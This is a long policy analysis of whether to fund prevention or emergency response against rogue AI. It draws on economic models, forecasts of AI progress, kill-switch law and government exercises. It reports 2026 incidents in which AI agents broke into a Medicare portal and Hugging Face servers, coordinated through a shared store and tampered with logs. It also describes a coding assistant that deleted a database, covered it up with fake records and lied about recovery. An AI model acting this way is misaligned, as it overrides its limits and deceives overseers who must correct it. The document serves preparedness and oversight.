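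The self-insurance in the table also works every time. In 1991 Eric Briys and colleagues found that when self-insurance might fail, risk-averse people don't necessarily buy more of it, because the worst outcome is then to pay for protection and still suffer the full loss. Suppose the self-insurance in the table cuts the loss by 40 half the time and otherwise does nothing. The average is still 60, but the equivalent certain sum falls from 52.0 to 44.9, barely more than for spending nothing. Nobody has had to remove a highly capable rogue AI, so a plan to do it resembles self-insurance that might fail.

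### When the probabilities are unknown

Ambiguity aversion, unlike risk aversion, is a dislike of unknown probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one where the chance is either 25% or 75% and nobody can tell which. Since experts disagree so much about rogue AI, ambiguity aversion might matter more here than risk aversion.

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, find conditions under which it raises self-insurance and lowers self-protection. In their model, an ambiguity-averse person behaves like a pessimist, who gives extra weight to the scenarios with the worst prospects. The person acts as if the probability of a loss were

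p̂ = E[p × φ′(U)] / E[φ′(U)]

Here E is the average over the possible scenarios, U is the person's expected utility in a scenario, and φ′(U) is a weight that grows as U falls. If the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the plain average is 40%. If the worse scenario gets twice the weight of the better one, p̂ is about 47%.

A pessimist values self-insurance more because it pays out when there is a loss. If self-protection lowers the chance of a loss by the same number of percentage points in each scenario, its benefit is the same whichever scenario is true. But its cost feels higher to a pessimist, who expects to be paying it more often after a loss, when money is scarce. So the pessimist spends less on self-protection.

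The result depends on several conditions. Ambiguity must be limited to the probability of one outcome, which is always the case if there are just two outcomes. The loss must leave the person badly off, and people must become more willing to accept a given gamble as they get richer. Self-protection must reduce the probability of loss by the same number of percentage points in every scenario, or by fewer in the worse ones.

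The last condition explains why Arthur Snow reached a different conclusion in 2011. In his model, self-protection removes the same proportion of the risk in every scenario, and ambiguity aversion then raises both self-insurance and self-protection. The difference is easy to see with the two scenarios of 20% and 60%:

- A measure that takes 8 points off each leaves 12% and 52%. The gap between them is still 40 points.
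- A measure that removes a fifth of each leaves 16% and 48%, so the gap shrinks to 32 points.
- A measure that takes 14 points off the lower figure and 2 off the higher leaves 6% and 58%, and the gap grows to 52 points.

All three lower the average from 40% to 32%. The second also reduces the ambiguity, as an ambiguity-averse person would want, while the third increases it.

These conditions suggest that ambiguity aversion might affect different kinds of prevention differently. An alignment method that works well if alignment is easy, but hardly at all if it is hard, resembles the third measure. A limit on training that stops most dangerous systems from being built, however hard alignment is, is closer to the second. An ambiguity-averse government might therefore prefer the limit, if it could enforce it, so not knowing the odds is not enough on its own to justify funding response.

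It is also unclear whether governments should be ambiguity-averse at all. Courbage and colleagues report the criticism that models of ambiguity aversion don't make clear how people should update their beliefs, and that they lead to plans people later want to abandon. Staging relies on planners updating their beliefs consistently and sticking to the agreed rule, so anyone who uses both ambiguity aversion and staging to defend a mixed budget has to explain how the two arguments fit together.

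### When the outcome is all or nothing

All these results assume that response acts as self-insurance, meaning that it reduces the size of a loss. Sometimes it does, as when defenders clear a rogue system out of the banking network in one week instead of five. The system has still escaped, but it does less damage.

In the two invented scenarios at the start, by contrast, defenders either remove the rogue system or lose control for good. Spending on response makes the disaster less likely but no smaller. In economic terms, such a response is a second stage of self-protection, so the finding that cautious people always want more self-insurance doesn't apply to it.

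Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded" if it does great damage but people can still contain it, though doing so may take enormous resources. They call it "strict" if it is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Response can work as insurance in bounded cases because it can still reduce the loss. It can also make a strict loss of control less likely, but it can do nothing after one occurs.

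Extinction also removes an objection to self-protection. The risk-averse person in the table found self-protection unattractive because it left less money after a loss, but nobody needs money after extinction. Courbage and colleagues cite a similar result for individuals. People who are averse to ambiguity will pay more to reduce their risk of death, provided that money is worth more to them alive than dead. If the same holds for a whole society, ambiguity aversion is a reason to spend more on lowering the probability of extinction, but it doesn't favour doing so through prevention or through a timely response.

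Many responses to rogue AI would reduce both the severity and the probability of losses. A team that disconnects infected data centres, for example, might shorten a blackout and also make a permanent takeover less likely. Economists call this self-insurance-cum-protection. According to the survey by Courbage and colleagues, when only two outcomes are possible, more risk-averse people buy more of it if the last pound spent reduces the loss by more than a pound. Spending on a response unit could easily meet that condition for a large but limited disaster.

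The insurance argument is therefore most convincing for incidents of intermediate size, where it justifies paying somewhat more than the expected savings for a response that works reliably. For extinction, planners still have to compare how much risk each pound removes, as in the worked example.

### What managers do about zebra mussels

People who manage invasive species have had to make a similar choice with real budgets. They can spend on keeping a species out or on controlling it once it has arrived. Control may have to continue forever, because the survivors breed. *Risk and Nonindigenous Species Management* (Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues, 2005) treats this as the kind of problem Ehrlich and Becker described.

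Managers of invasive species appear to spend too little on prevention. *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (2002) estimates that society could benefit from spending up to $324,000 a year to keep zebra mussels out of a single lake with a power plant, because the mussels clog the plant's cooling system. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 on all aquatic invaders in all American lakes.

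Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues suggest in *Take a risk* (2007) that caution could be part of the reason. They simulated a lake in the American Midwest that mussels have an 8.3% chance of invading each year if nobody tries to prevent it. A manager divides spending between prevention, which lowers that chance, and control, which kills mussels that have already arrived. They compared a manager who is indifferent to risk with three who are increasingly averse to it.

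The more risk-averse managers spent less on prevention and more on control. With a 3% discount rate, the average yearly chance of invasion was the same for the slightly risk-averse manager as for the one indifferent to risk, but it was 40% higher for the moderately risk-averse manager and 115% higher for the highly risk-averse one. The direction of the result didn't change when the researchers varied the main biological and cost assumptions from a tenth to three and a half times their original values.

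The cautious managers preferred control because they could be more certain of its benefit. Control kills mussels that are already there, but a manager who pays for prevention and sees no mussels never learns whether the money kept them out or they would have stayed away anyway. The chance of invasion was far below one half, and in that range the simple theory predicts that caution increases prevention. Caution seems to have favored control instead because control was a reliable alternative.

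Finnoff and colleagues also find that society is worse off under the cautious managers. This finding needs careful interpretation because a risk-averse person willingly accepts a lower average result in return for less uncertainty. But a government that manages thousands of lakes can spread its risks, so it has less reason to be so cautious about each one.

The comparison with rogue AI is imperfect in ways that affect the budget. In the model, even a full infestation only halves the power plant's output, so the loss is never total. Mussels also don't study the manager's methods and adapt to them, as a rogue AI might. Most importantly, the manager pays for control after seeing the mussels, whereas most of the money for response capacity must be spent before any AI has escaped. An official who funds a response unit may never learn whether it would have worked or whether anyone needed it, which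 makes the unit as uncertain an investment as prevention.

Officials who think like the cautious managers might therefore neglect both until something goes wrong, and then spend generously to deal with the system responsible. *On Prevention and Control of an Uncertain Biological Invasion* (Olson and Roy, 2005) also shows that a mix isn't always best, even for invasive species. The cheapest policy can be all prevention or all control, depending partly on how fast the invader grows. Nobody has measured that growth rate for a rogue AI.

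## How likely it is that there would be time to respond

Rogue AI has no measured growth rate. The nearest substitutes are forecasts of how fast AI is improving and records of how long people took to notice AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. These concern two speeds that people often confuse. The forecasts are about how fast AI capabilities grow, while the records bear on how fast a single escaped system could do irreversible harm.

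If an escaped system needs T days to reach the point where nobody can remove it, and defenders get their first usable warning after D days, they have T − D days to respond.

### How rapid growth shortens the window

A better model next year doesn't make a copy of today's model spread faster. Rapid growth shortens the window only indirectly, mainly because a system that escapes on a given date is likely to be more capable. Such a system would probably be better at breaking into computers, which lowers T, and at hiding, which raises D.

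Rapid progress also leaves less time between the first clumsy escapes and the first dangerous ones. If the two are separated by two years of progress at the old rate, doubling the rate leaves one year to learn from the early failures, but an emergency powers law would still take as long to pass. Defenders may also face a wider gap in capability, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. With a three-month delay, doubling the rate puts defenders behind by what used to be six months of progress.

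It is less likely that an escaped system would keep improving at the pace of the company it left. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats AI capability as the product of training compute and better methods. Testing new methods takes additional computing power. A system scattered across rented servers and home computers would have little computing power. To improve quickly, it would have to take over a large data centre or stay unnoticed inside its developer's own.

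Slow AI progress doesn't guarantee a slow takeover either. If companies took 20 years to build a system that could take over in six hours, defenders would still have only six hours once it escaped.

### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

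The main measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

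METR's estimate is better evidence that T is falling than that D is rising, because it is restricted to well-specified tasks. Breaking into a server is such a task, since an attempt either works or fails, but hiding for months while gathering money and computers is not.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers' work. If half of past progress came from better methods and half from more computing power, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding new methods, that takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses this reasoning, allows for good ideas getting harder to find, and estimates about ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If research work goes ten times as fast, a misbehaving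 model that goes unnoticed inside a company for a month could affect what would have been ten months of research at the old pace.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also brought their forecasts forward after METR's report. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, AI will have gone from automating research to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in less than a year.

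The forecasters' methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Extending the recent rate of progress gives July or September 2027. Among the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate of the acceleration, the median is February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They haven't settled on an explanation for the error.

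Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised. He notes that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely heavily on METR's report. Cotra also works at METR, though not on this assessment, and Lifland commented on her article.

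Despite rapid progress, the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, according to both Anthropic and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). However, METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, a company can miss such a threshold even when it is looking for it.

### How long people took to notice real incidents

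The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about D, the delay before a warning, but little about T, because none of them came close to being irreversible.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models have. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

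The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it emailed the agency, and nine more before the prime minister's office found out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

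The Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for others in a shared software store. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found that agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After agents crashed the store in early July, OpenAI secured and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

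On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The intrusion ended on 13 July after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped detect the attack and cut the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events from days to hours. Commercial AI models refused to process the attack code, so the company had to use an open-weight model. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to a research cluster there.

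| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11 July |
| Victim notices | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 13 July, from its own monitoring |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 20 July, 9 days later |
| Time from break-in until the victim knows who did it | 84 days | 9 days |

In the Hugging Face case, the first unauthorised internet access came 46 days before the break-in and the June alert came 14 days before it, but the people who saw these warning signs didn't recognise how serious they were. Such warnings are useful only if someone who understands them has the authority to act.

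Better monitoring could greatly reduce the delay. OpenAI says its current system, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may overstate the system's performance, because OpenAI had improved a monitor with hindsight of this incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

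Both incidents were much easier to stop than a true escape would be. The models were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the activity by shutting down their runs, without having to find thousands of independent copies.

### Why visible incidents can't rule out fast ones

People have drawn different lessons from the Hugging Face attack. Jack Clark of Anthropic worries in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that AI systems coordinate better than people and move much faster. According to OpenAI's account, though, some of the agents in the attack got in each other's way, and many spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grading system didn't use. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

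These incidents show that people sometimes get a warning while they can still act, but not how often, because a system that hides successfully never enters the record. A completed takeover would be hard to miss, so its absence from the record is evidence that none has happened. The record can't rule out a system that is hiding now, and it is even weaker evidence about more capable future systems.

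A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose you think it equally likely that all escapes are clumsy or that a fifth of them involve a system that is good at hiding. Investigators then discover ten escapes, all of them clumsy. If investigators discovered every escape, the probability of the second possibility would fall from 50% to about 10%. But if they discovered 90% of clumsy escapes and only 5% of the others, it would fall only to about 47%.

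Retrospective searches can uncover what nobody noticed at the time, as happened with the Medicare breach, but they depend on reliable records. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs to trick the scoring system. A more capable system might tamper with logs well enough to mislead investigators.

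### Which warning signs would come early enough

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a warning system modelled on the one intelligence agencies use to anticipate military attacks. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven indicators, the behaviours to watch for, and separates them from indications, the documented cases of those behaviours. The last column of the table is a judgement, informed by the incidents of 2026, about when each indicator would appear.

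| Indicator | Possible sign | Would it come early enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Odd network connections, requests for permissions, data transfers | Often, since a system usually needs access before it can escape |
| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning | Yes, if the reasoning stays readable and honest |
| Manipulation | Attempts to get access through staff or other AI systems | Possibly, if somebody reports them |
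| Deception | Different behaviour in tests and real use | Often only after release |
| Self-preservation | Hidden errors, resistance to being switched off | Often only when somebody tries to intervene |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training) | Good test results but failures in new situations | Early, but too common to predict an escape |
| Drift in the model or its behaviour | Unrecorded changes, gradual loss of reliability | Only if the danger also grows gradually |

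Unauthorised resource acquisition looks like the most useful warning sign. A system can hide its goals more easily than its need for computers, credentials and network connections, and defenders can look for attempts to get these without understanding the system's motives. This sign appeared weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A very capable system might still disguise its activity as ordinary work.

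Deception can also slow the response after people notice a problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a coding assistant deleted a live database and covered it up with more than 4,000 fake records. It also falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

All seven behaviours had already occurred by February 2026, so seeing one of them again is a weak warning. A regulator would need to track how often each occurs and how capable the systems involved are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a breakdown of control in which corrective measures no longer work. Levels 2 to 4 describe increasingly common and serious incidents. The scale suits a danger that builds gradually, but a single capable system could take the world straight from level 2 to level 5.

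### A rough estimate

The estimate of s should include only escapes that could become irreversible if nobody intervened. The Medicare agent doesn't seem to qualify, since OpenAI found no sign that it had established lasting access. Counting every minor breach as a slow escape would make the estimate much too high.

One way to estimate s is to consider systems about as capable as the models of 2026 separately from those that outperform top experts at nearly everything. The table shows how three people might do this, using judgements rather than measurements as inputs.

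| View | Share of serious escapes involving 2026-level systems | Chance of a usable window with those | Chance with far more capable systems | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rapid progress and successful hiding | 20% | 70% | 2% | 0.16 |
| Takes both possibilities seriously | 50% | 90% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Expects gradual progress and visible failures | 85% | 90% | 40% | 0.83 |

The evidence from 2026 gives some support to the high figures for current systems. There is no comparable evidence about far more capable systems, so people whose estimates are 2% and 40% can both claim to fit the evidence so far. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, but they don't consider artificial general intelligence. Even a gradual loss of control may give no usable warning if people hand over control in steps too small to alarm anyone.

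A value of about one half for s seems reasonable for the next few years, but so does anything from below 0.2 to above 0.8. The forecasts of rapid progress affect s mainly through the first column of figures. If the person in the middle row accepts them and lowers the share of 2026-level systems from 50% to 20%, s falls from 0.55 to 0.34. In the worked example, that would cut the best amount to spend on response from about 4.6 units to 2.1.

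### What should change the estimate

Tests with hidden systems would be more informative than more incidents. Testers could place AI agents in a realistic, isolated network, instruct them to stay hidden, and measure how many the defenders find and how quickly. Because the testers would know how many agents they hid, they could count the ones that were never found. Twenty trials would usually be enough to distinguish a 90% detection rate from a 50% one. But a model that recognised the test might hide less well than it could, so a good result for the defenders would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

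The estimate of s should rise if defenders keep finding such agents within hours as the models improve, or if escaped systems prove unable to do much without their developers' computers. Evidence that AI progress is slowing would also justify raising it, but by less. Another clumsy agent that somebody catches quickly should make little difference.

The estimate should fall if investigators find a system that copied its own weights and ran undetected for months, or if models learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning. It should also fall if agents start taking over well-defended networks in minutes instead of hours, or if METR finds the same acceleration at other companies and on open-ended tasks such as long-term planning.

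## What response capacity could achieve and what it costs

An escape that leaves time to act still ends in disaster if the defenders can't use that time. The worked example used an invented figure for how much response spending helps them use it. Evidence from technical studies, legal research and exercises with officials suggests that spending helps far more while a rogue system is running on a few known machines than after it has spread around the world.

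### Last resorts against a system that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assumes a threat so grave that leaders would accept enormous damage to stop it.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it, because buildings and modern devices give varying amounts of protection. It could also destroy the power and communications people would need to keep fighting, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts it is viable.

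Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. But the internet has no central switch, so many organisations in several countries would have to act together. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, traffic control and public safety, which depend on the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

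Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Some programs would use up the computing power it needs, and others would hunt down and delete its copies. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other two measures and would do less harm, but the idea is still highly speculative. A hunter that people can reliably control may be too restricted to win, and removing the restrictions might turn it into a second rogue AI. The hunter's operators could give it an advantage by running it on entire data centres.

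Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention all the more important. In the product rule, g is close to 1 once a capable system has spread this far, and adding more of these measures would hardly change it. His conclusion doesn't extend to response in general, because he leaves out local measures and anything that needs long negotiations with other countries. He argues that governments would have better options than acting alone if they negotiated before a crisis.

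### Cutting the power to a known data centre

Stopping a system in a known location is much easier, and the difficulty lies in getting someone to do it. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Vermeer calling a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", because someone only has to unplug a cable.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if the American government decided to cut off a rogue AI's electricity. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify.

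In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The original developer can't switch the agent off because it doesn't control the adapted version. Legal preparation matters most in less extreme cases like this one, because officials might ignore the law if civilisation were at stake.

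Cutting the power is the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

| Step | Who would have to act | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer or the firm using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its accounts voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | Nobody has a complete list of its accounts |
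| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' hardware |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre companies | Many firms have to cooperate, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut it off from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup generators keep the site running |

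Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully carry out the last step quickly. They identify five failure modes, including difficulty finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, and cutting the power is at best a weak fallback.

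In an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. But the section refers to connecting facilities and to generating and delivering electricity, so it is far from clear that officials could use it to cut off a single customer.

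In May 2026 the department used this power for nearly the opposite purpose. It authorised PJM, a regional grid operator, to have data centres run their backup generators during severe shortages, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*. E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has put the capacity of the country's idle backup generators at 35 gigawatts. A government can achieve less by disconnecting data centres from the grid as they get better at running without it.

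Colgan and colleagues point out that the six steps wouldn't fail independently, because an adversarial system would try to make them fail together. If each step failed half the time and the failures were independent, the chance of all six failing would be less than 2%. If there were also a one-in-five chance that a single cause disabled every step, the chance of total failure would be about 21%, and a seventh step of the same kind would hardly lower it. Money would be better spent on a step that fails for different reasons, such as a switch that works only by hand.

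These findings apply only to the United States, and only to systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Finding the hardware may also be harder than it seems. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue system are smaller and more numerous than the large clusters a regulator would normally track.

### Who may order a shutdown

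In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

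The bill would do little in the middle-range scenario. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model, so the mid-sized firm would probably be exempt. The original developer might be covered but couldn't shut down the adapted copy. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

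The penalty for ignoring an order, up to $20 million a day, may also be too low. It equals only about 15% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, though it is about 15 times daily revenue for one that takes in $500 million.

Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

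The gap is wider in Britain. *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published in September 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, proposes improving emergency preparedness through the planned AI bill and other measures. According to TIME, the centre warns that the government lacks the emergency powers to respond to AI-enabled disasters, such as disruption of critical infrastructure. The centre wants officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information, and to restrict public access to their AI models in an emergency.

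The power to demand information would mainly speed up verification, and the power to restrict access would help contain the model as long as the company still controls it. Neither power would retrieve copies that have already left the company's servers.

A year later the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The article's title quotes the objection that superintelligences created in the United States would still overwhelm Britain. This is a good reason not to expect a British switch to stop foreign developers, but a weaker reason to go without powers over systems running in British data centres.

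### What officials chose in exercises

RAND has tested how American officials might handle such a crisis in its "Day After AGI" series (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

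In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

Participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so a wrong guess could mean threatening the country whose help they needed most. They also favoured more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow.

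They looked for measures worth taking regardless of who was to blame. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and the military, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In all four runs they wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a selective shutdown was possible, or how much it would harm the economy. They also wanted a detailed response plan, a quick way to analyse unfamiliar AI models, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a channel to China set up in advance for this kind of emergency. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

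Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercises, later found little reason to rely on the pulses.

An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows whom to call. It can't show whether the missing capabilities would work or be worth the money, because participants never had to use them and could ask for anything without keeping to a budget. The designers decided how fast the crisis would develop and that investigators would identify the culprit within a week, so the results are not evidence of how long a response window would be. Eleven of the 12 participants in the third run were analysts, nine of them junior, so that run is a poor guide to what a real cabinet would choose.

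RAND plans to repeat the scenario with changes, such as giving participants a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing groups with and without this ability would show whether it changes their decisions. Governments would need live drills, in which engineers actually disconnect something, to find out whether anyone could carry out those decisions.

### The cheap gaps and the expensive ones

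*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), looks for gaps in detection, escalation and containment. It finds no agreement on the best warning signs of a loss of control. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited independent checking. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential for containment but may not be enough, and containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

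Some of these gaps would cost far less to close than others. The table combines them with the needs that participants raised in the exercises. The costs are rough judgements.

| Gap | What would close it | Cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared definition or warning signs | Agreement between governments and developers | Low | Faster verification |
| No threshold for an emergency | A written rule, agreed in advance | Low | Less argument about when to act |
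| Missing or untested legal authority | New legislation | Low in money, high in political effort | Faster authorisation |
| Officials don't know whom to call | Contact lists and regular drills | Low, but recurring | Faster authorisation and containment |
| No rapid analysis of unfamiliar models | A specialist team or standing agreements with AI companies | Medium | Faster verification and attribution |
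| Unproven containment methods | Research and live testing | Medium to high | More reliable containment |
| Vulnerable infrastructure | Manual controls, secure communications and backup systems | High | More time, and less damage from a shutdown |

Suppose the 30 days unprepared defenders need in the slow scenario consist of 8 days to verify the threat, 15 to authorise a response and 7 to contain the system. If a new law, an agreed threshold, contact lists and drills cut authorisation to 3 days, the total falls to 18 days, just within that scenario's 21-day window. Cutting the total to 5 days might take specialists on permanent call, tested tools and new hardware, at perhaps a hundred times the cost. This extra spending changes the outcome only when the window is between 5 and 18 days.

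The first unit of response spending may therefore achieve much more than the worked example assumed, and the last unit much less. Suppose the cheap measures cost 0.1 units and halve the danger from slow escapes. They would then be worth funding ahead of prevention if just 1.4% of escapes were slow, compared with a fifth in that example. If they removed only a tenth of that danger, the threshold would still be only about 7%. Most people who want to put nearly everything into prevention could accept this much response spending without changing their minds about the rest.

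The cheap measures have limits, because a law doesn't help defenders who can't find the system. Some expensive measures are also useless without the cheap ones. For example, a team with containment tools can't use them if nobody has the authority to approve it.

Hardened infrastructure can also protect against storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks. If a $10 billion programme provides $9 billion in benefits against these threats, its protection against rogue AI only has to be worth $1 billion for the programme to break even. Equipment that would be useful only against a rogue AI should usually come last.

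### False alarms, collateral damage and abuse

A response team has to act on uncertain warnings, so some of its shutdowns will be mistakes. Suppose a dangerous escape happens once in 20 years and monitoring catches it nine times out of ten. If monitoring also raises two false alarms a year, only about 2% of all alarms are real.

Whether to act on such an alarm depends on how much the measure costs and how much damage it would prevent. If isolating one data centre for a day costs $20 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a real escape, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.2%. The team should isolate the data centre after every such alarm. If disconnecting a national network costs $50 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage, the chance has to exceed 10%, so the team should look for more evidence first. Even if the team only isolated one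 data centre for a day each time, the 40 false alarms in 20 years would cost $800 million. A budget for response capacity should include that sum as well as salaries and equipment.

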